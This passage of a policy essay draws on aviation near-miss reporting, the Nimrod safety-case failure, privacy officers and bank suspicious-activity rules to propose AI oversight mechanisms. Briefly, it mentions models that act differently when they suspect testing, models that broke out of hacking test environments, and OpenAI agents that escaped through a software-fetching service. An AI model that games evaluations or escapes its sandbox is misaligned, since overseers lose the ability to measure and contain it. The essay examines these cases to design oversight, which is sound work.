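An evaluation is the part of this paperwork most likely to surprise the company that commissions it, because staff don't know the result in advance. But a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices grow a pathogen, for example, may be excellent science and still finish too late to inform the decision to release that model. Anthropic describes this problem with its own biological research. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but says that more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Quick tests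 avoid the delay, but models now pass most of them.

Test results can also become outdated, because users and developers often make a model more capable after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months for this reason, but seven of the 12 frameworks in the SaferAI study barely addressed the problem or ignored it.

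A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

The most common way to make a test meaningless is to attach no consequence to the result. Most of the 12 companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Several also measure risk against what their competitors have released. If each company accepts whatever risk its rivals accept, all of them can pass their own tests while the standard gets weaker.

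A company's response to an unclear test result matters as much as its response to a clear one. For example, a model might score 55, with a margin of error of 10, on a test where 60 marks the danger level. A company that had promised to add safeguards unless a model was clearly below that level would add them, while a company that had promised them only once a model was clearly above it could release the same model without them. Both would have run the test, published the score and kept their promise. Anthropic's 2025 rule resembled the first promise, which helps explain how inconclusive biology tests could lead to real filters.

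## Which design features have kept reporting useful?

Regulators in other fields have also tried to design reports that people act on. The US aviation regulator protects pilots who admit mistakes, and the British military asks for a written argument that an aircraft is safe. Under American privacy law, companies' privacy officers had to work out what a vague duty meant. US bank regulators now want to judge banks by results.

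### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport in poor visibility. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

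*50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA, 2026) traces NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have used it to report errors and hazards since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their errors to the agency that can suspend their licences.

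Suppose a captain lands at Los Angeles in heavy rain and turns onto closed pavement because the painted X marking it is hard to see. He stops in time and nobody is hurt, but he may have broken a federal rule. That evening he fills in NASA's reporting form, which takes about half an hour.

Filing the form gives him limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that he broke the rule, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence if he meets the conditions set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

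- he broke the rule by accident;
- the event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that he lacks the skill to fly;
- the FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- he can prove that he sent the report within 10 days of the mistake, or of the date when he should have noticed it.

These conditions prevent a careless pilot from using the form to avoid penalties. Filing a report won't protect the captain after a crash, nor will it protect someone the FAA has recently caught breaking the rules.

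NASA stamps the report with the date and time, and two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, look for urgent hazards, combine reports on the same event, and choose which need closer study. If they choose the captain's, one of them may phone him to ask what he could see from the cockpit. The analysts then remove his name and anything else that could identify him. NASA sends him the strip from the top of the form as his proof for the FAA, and destroys the original.

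When analysts see a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, though NASA can't order repairs. In 2023 they sent an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but that the airport would repaint and enlarge the X marking and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA also publishes reports without names in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter, so that other pilots can learn from the mistakes.

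### A flood that experts can read

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

According to the *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 NASA filing, a contractor processes the reports for about $3 million a year. NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year, so each costs roughly $24 to process. A large volume of reports therefore need not produce the crying wolf effect if experts screen every one. At the same price, reading all 4.8 million SARs from fiscal 2025 would cost about $115 million, less than a tenth of the penalties FinCEN imposed that year. The real cost would probably be higher, because banks are usually less sure than pilots of what happened.

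Even so, alerts haven't kept pace with reports. NASA's figures work out to about one alert per 190 reports up to 2013, and one per 600 in the following decade. One possible reason is that about 85 percent of reports now come through airlines' internal schemes, and the airlines may already have dealt with the hazards.

The evidence that the system makes flying safer is mostly individual repairs and rule changes. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. NASA has an interest in the programme's reputation, but replies like the one from Los Angeles show that at least some reports lead to action. NASA acknowledges that nobody can say how many accidents the system has prevented. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same 50 years.

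Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how often something happens. Reports to ASRS fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports to a separate voluntary scheme falling from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation thought that safety might have improved, but also that fewer people might be taking part. Immunity also biases the reports, since a pilot has more reason to report a mistake that a controller probably saw than one that nobody noticed. NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify ASRS reports.

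### A near-miss system for AI

An AI equivalent would be a neutral body, separate from the attorney general who can sue developers. It would take reports of near misses from engineers and outside evaluators and warn every developer. After Anthropic's three break-ins, it could have sent every other developer a two-line alert to check its test environments for live internet connections and its fictional targets for names too close to those of real organisations. Instead, developers learned of one another's failures from public announcements.

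Confidentiality would be harder to provide for AI companies, because only a handful of them could have trained a model that hacks a major website, whereas thousands of captains could have made the mistake at Los Angeles. The body could describe the fault in the test setup and leave out what the model did afterwards, though people in the industry might still guess which company it was.

An AI version of ASRS would also have to decide whom to protect. ASRS protects individuals, not airlines. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so the equivalent of immunity would be protection from retaliation by the employer. SB 53 gives some employees that protection but leaves out many other people, including outside evaluators. Immunity for the company itself would be riskier, because the company could report a dangerous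 shortcut as an honest mistake. Pilots have more reason to avoid such shortcuts because they share the danger with their passengers.

NASA's practice of destroying original reports would not suit serious AI incidents, because investigators need the logs. Aviation avoids this problem by keeping accidents and crimes out of ASRS. California could likewise keep its mandatory incident reports and add a confidential channel for incidents below the legal threshold, as most of the 2026 break-ins were.

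### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Petrochemical plant operators, for instance, have to submit one to their regulator (Sujan, 2016). A safety case differs from a checklist because its author has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion.

An AI company might claim that it can test a model's hacking skills without letting the model reach outside computers. It could split this into three smaller claims, that the test machines have no route to the internet, that a monitor will stop the model if it finds one anyway, and that staff respond to the monitor's alarms within minutes. The evidence might be a scan of the network, a trial in which staff planted a hidden route, and a record of response times. A critic can then challenge a specific claim. A reviewer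 of the first claim would have had good reason to ask about the software-fetching service through which OpenAI's agents escaped, while someone ticking a box for "isolated test environment" could have missed it.

Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the inquiry into the best-known failure of a safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled seeing diagrams that were yards long and warned that complexity gives false comfort.

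### How the Nimrod's safety case became paperwork

On September 2, 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had most likely overflowed and touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression and was out of the crew's reach. All 14 people on board died.

The aircraft had a safety case, which engineers had finished the previous year. In the summary of his 2009 Nimrod Review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Three organizations had worked on it:

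- The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. It left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and the fire risk from the hot pipe fell into both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the work was complete.
- The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod didn't read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated the fire risk as "tolerable".
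- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, and Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed it was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as a "tickbox" exercise. The crews and engineers who operated the aircraft took no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a warning.

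Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE's engineers had already listed the danger as Hazard H73, so this conclusion doesn't rest on hindsight alone. The process still failed because nobody had to resolve the hazard before sign-off.

Haddon-Cave's remedies keep the safety case but change who writes it and how. He recommended calling it a "risk case", so that authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove the aircraft safe. It should be short and easy to understand, with the most serious hazards first. The people who fly and maintain the aircraft should help to write it. Each type of aircraft should have a single risk case and a single risk register, which the regulator would own and keep up to date. He also wanted an independent airworthiness authority, and the government announced a new military aviation authority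 in December 2009, as UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records.

Many of his criticisms had been made before. Several years before the Nimrod fire, witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry complained that consultants wrote railway safety cases and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. These faults still appeared in military aviation after being widely publicized in the rail industry.

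### What the evidence says about safety cases

Supporters argue that safety cases make a company think for itself. Wilkinson, replying to a critique by the engineer Nancy Leveson, wrote that the requirements were neither cheap nor easy to meet, and that they forced operators to take much more responsibility for managing risk. But Sujan cites studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. *Safety Cases*, a later review of the research, still asks which methods could show whether safety cases work. The Nimrod disaster is only one example of how a safety case can fail, so it can't show how often safety cases prevent disasters.

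Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest AI equivalent discussed so far, because they present an argument for a conclusion that outsiders can challenge, as METR did. Many model cards list test scores without a connected argument, so reviewers have less to challenge. SB 53 requires only summaries of a company's risk assessments.

A law that required safety cases could borrow Haddon-Cave's remedies. The company would list every unresolved hazard, name the executive who accepted it, and confirm that the outside reviewer had read the underlying tests. The engineers who run each safeguard would help write the section on it. At Anthropic, engineers doing this might have noticed the eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers sooner.

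One of Haddon-Cave's remedies does not transfer well to AI. He wanted to bring the writing of safety cases in-house, by which he meant that the regulator and the armed services, who use the aircraft, should take it over from the manufacturer, BAE. An AI company that writes its own safety case is in BAE's position. A closer equivalent to his proposal would be a safety case that a regulator owns, with contributions from the developer and the businesses that use the model.

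### Leaving the details to professionals

Because a company can treat detailed rules as a checklist, some scholars think a vaguer duty can produce better conduct if the company employs skilled people to interpret it. Research on corporate privacy officers both supports this idea and gives reasons to doubt it.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in the United States and four European countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found some of the strongest practices at leading American and German companies, although critics often called American privacy law weak because the country had no general privacy statute with detailed requirements. Privacy officers at these companies held senior positions, placed trained staff in business units and advised on new products while engineers were still designing them. In France and Spain, officers more often concentrated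 on formal duties, such as registering databases with the regulator.

The American officers said a vague law had helped them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish "unfair or deceptive" practices, a phrase nobody could reduce to a checklist. Executives therefore needed a privacy officer who could judge what customers would expect and what the FTC might object to next. State laws that made companies tell customers about stolen data made a wrong answer more damaging. In this account, vagueness worked because companies also faced an active regulator and public embarrassment.

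Ari Waldman, a law professor, reached a much bleaker conclusion after interviewing engineers, product managers and lawyers at technology companies. *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) found that privacy officers' ambitious ideas often failed to reach the people who designed products. Many engineers equated privacy with data security or with giving users a notice to read. Waldman later applied Edelman's theory to privacy and argued that privacy offices, training sessions and impact assessments often served as symbols of compliance, while companies kept collecting data much as before.

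Part of the disagreement probably comes from whom the researchers interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out officers with strong reputations, who had reason to describe their own work favourably. Waldman spoke to people lower in the company hierarchy, who might not know that a privacy officer had stopped a project before it reached them. But a privacy programme protects users only if it affects the product, so the engineers' accounts deserve more weight on whether it works. Both sets of findings come from interviews, so neither can show how common good practice is.

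The AI equivalent would be a head of safety who reports directly to the board and can delay a release. The White House Accord's internal teams and board committees could develop into something similar. SB 53 is similarly vague, but its low maximum fine gives a safety officer a weaker argument than the FTC gave privacy officers. Dutch banks also had discretion, though Dutch officials worked out the reporting criteria with the industry. An outside assessor could test whether safety staff have any influence by privately asking engineers which product decision the safety team last changed.

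### Telling banks what they can stop doing

Banks sometimes follow procedures that no law requires. In 2000 FinCEN suggested, as "a general rule of thumb", that a bank should report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. People later read this as requiring a separate review of every customer named in a SAR. In October 2025 FinCEN and four banking regulators clarified in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that no such requirement exists.

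Under the same guidance, cash deposits close to $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR. The landscaper's three deposits could still set off an alert, but the analyst would need to consider why he split them.

The most significant measure against defensive filing is that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). If they choose to document it, a short statement is enough in most cases. John Hurley, a senior Treasury official quoted by FinCEN (2025), said that SARs should not work by "overwhelming the system with noise".

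This should reduce one cause of needless reports. The analyst who reviewed the retired teacher's car sale, for example, could now close the alert without writing a justification. But an examiner who finds no explanation may be unable to tell a sensible decision from an alert that nobody read properly. The guidance could make it harder to catch a bank like TD Bank, whose staff had reasons to ignore suspicious transactions. It also doesn't change the law, so a cautious bank may keep documenting everything.

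For AI companies, the opposite rule, requiring a written reason for each decision not to report a borderline incident, makes more sense. They face few such incidents, so writing a paragraph on each would take little work. An official could later use that paragraph to distinguish an honest mistake from concealment.

### FinCEN's proposal to judge banks by results

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a much larger change, which it said would move banks away from "check-the-box" compliance and let them shift staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. Once a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could take certain supervisory or enforcement actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank ran it. They would also have to consult FinCEN first.

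The public could comment on the April proposal until June 9. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined it, published a similar one in July that would focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), still described these rules as proposals on October 26.

Banks have not yet worked under the reform, so nobody knows whether it would make reports more useful. Supporters can reasonably argue that a bank can't concentrate on serious criminals while examiners punish it for missing signatures.

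Critics fear that lighter supervision would excuse laxity. The FACT Coalition's *FACT Sheets* describes a sharp fall in enforcement against financial crime and "a more permissive compliance environment". Although the coalition is criticizing US policy in general, the proposal could make the problem worse. TD Bank's failures would surely have counted as serious by the end, but early on an examiner might have seen only late reports and a growing queue of alerts. If regulators have to wait until such problems become systemic, criminals have longer to exploit them.

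The proposal also separates the design of a bank's programme from its operation, and gives a bank more protection for failures in operation if the programme is well designed. This closely resembles the arrangement Krawiec criticised, in which a company was punished less if its programme looked good. FinCEN wants to reward effectiveness, but agencies largely don't track which reports help them, so examiners may have to judge effectiveness from documents.

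Regulators still punish banks. FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026, and *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (Meizlish, 2026) described a far larger penalty in October. But such cases take years and concern past conduct, so they are weak evidence of how regulators would behave under the new rules.

### An international assessment of the US system

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, has long graded countries separately on whether their laws meet 40 recommendations and whether their systems achieve 11 outcomes. It published its latest assessment of the United States on December 1 (FATF, 2026).

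*FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the United States was compliant or largely compliant with 30 recommendations, and that its effectiveness was high or substantial on nine outcomes. FATF counted the supervision of banks and other core financial firms among the country's strengths. It gave the lowest grade for two outcomes, transparency about who owns companies and supervision of businesses outside finance. Lawyers, accountants and estate agents, for example, don't have the full set of anti-money-laundering duties.

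Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, said FATF's assessment found that the US was falling short, while the US Treasury presented it as recognition that the system works. The grades give some support to both readings, because FATF thought the system was capable where it applied but objected to what the system didn't cover.

Cutting paperwork can go too far, as the ownership rules show. FinCEN originally planned to make about 32 million companies report who owned or controlled them. It later exempted all domestic companies, which left an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. FATF's assessors found that the United States had not shown that this narrower duty was proportionate to the risks. They also said that investigators could identify owners in complex cases, but that slow access to scattered information limited systematic work.

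FATF's assessors visited in March, so they didn't test FinCEN's April proposal. Opponents of the proposal could cite FATF's praise for bank supervision to ask why FinCEN wants to loosen something that works, while supporters could cite it to argue that mature supervisors can be trusted with more discretion.

An AI regulator could copy FATF's separate grades, with one for whether a company had published every required document and another for whether its safeguards worked. The second grade would have to use small, measurable results, such as how often a monitor caught a planted escape route. Copying FinCEN's idea of acting only on serious failures would be a mistake, since the Hugging Face attack began with one unnoticed flaw.

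Inspections like Italy's, the reporting fee that Takáts proposed and better feedback to banks address some of the same failures.

| Feature | Failure it resists | Strength of evidence | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | Under-reporting | Moderate: 50 years of documented repairs, but no count of accidents prevented | A neutral body that takes near-miss reports from staff and warns all developers |
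| Argued safety cases | Cosmetic compliance | Weak: few studies of whether they work, and a notorious failure | A short argument for each release, with unresolved hazards listed and a reviewer who has read the tests |
| Professional discretion | Cosmetic compliance | Mixed: interviews with officers and engineers conflict | A head of safety who can delay a release, with private interviews of engineers as a check |
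| No duty to document a decision not to report | Defensive filing | Untested | The reverse: a brief record of every borderline decision |
| Judging results | Defensive filing and cosmetic compliance | Untested in US banking; FinCEN's rule was still a proposal in late October 2026 | Separate grades for complete documents and working safeguards |
| Inspections followed by enforcement | Under-reporting | Moderate: a comparison of 736 Italian banks | Inspectors who can read a developer's logs |
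| A fee for each report | Defensive filing | Theory only | Unnecessary while few companies report |
| Feedback on each report | Defensive filing | Little tried | A reply that tells the developer whether the report was useful |
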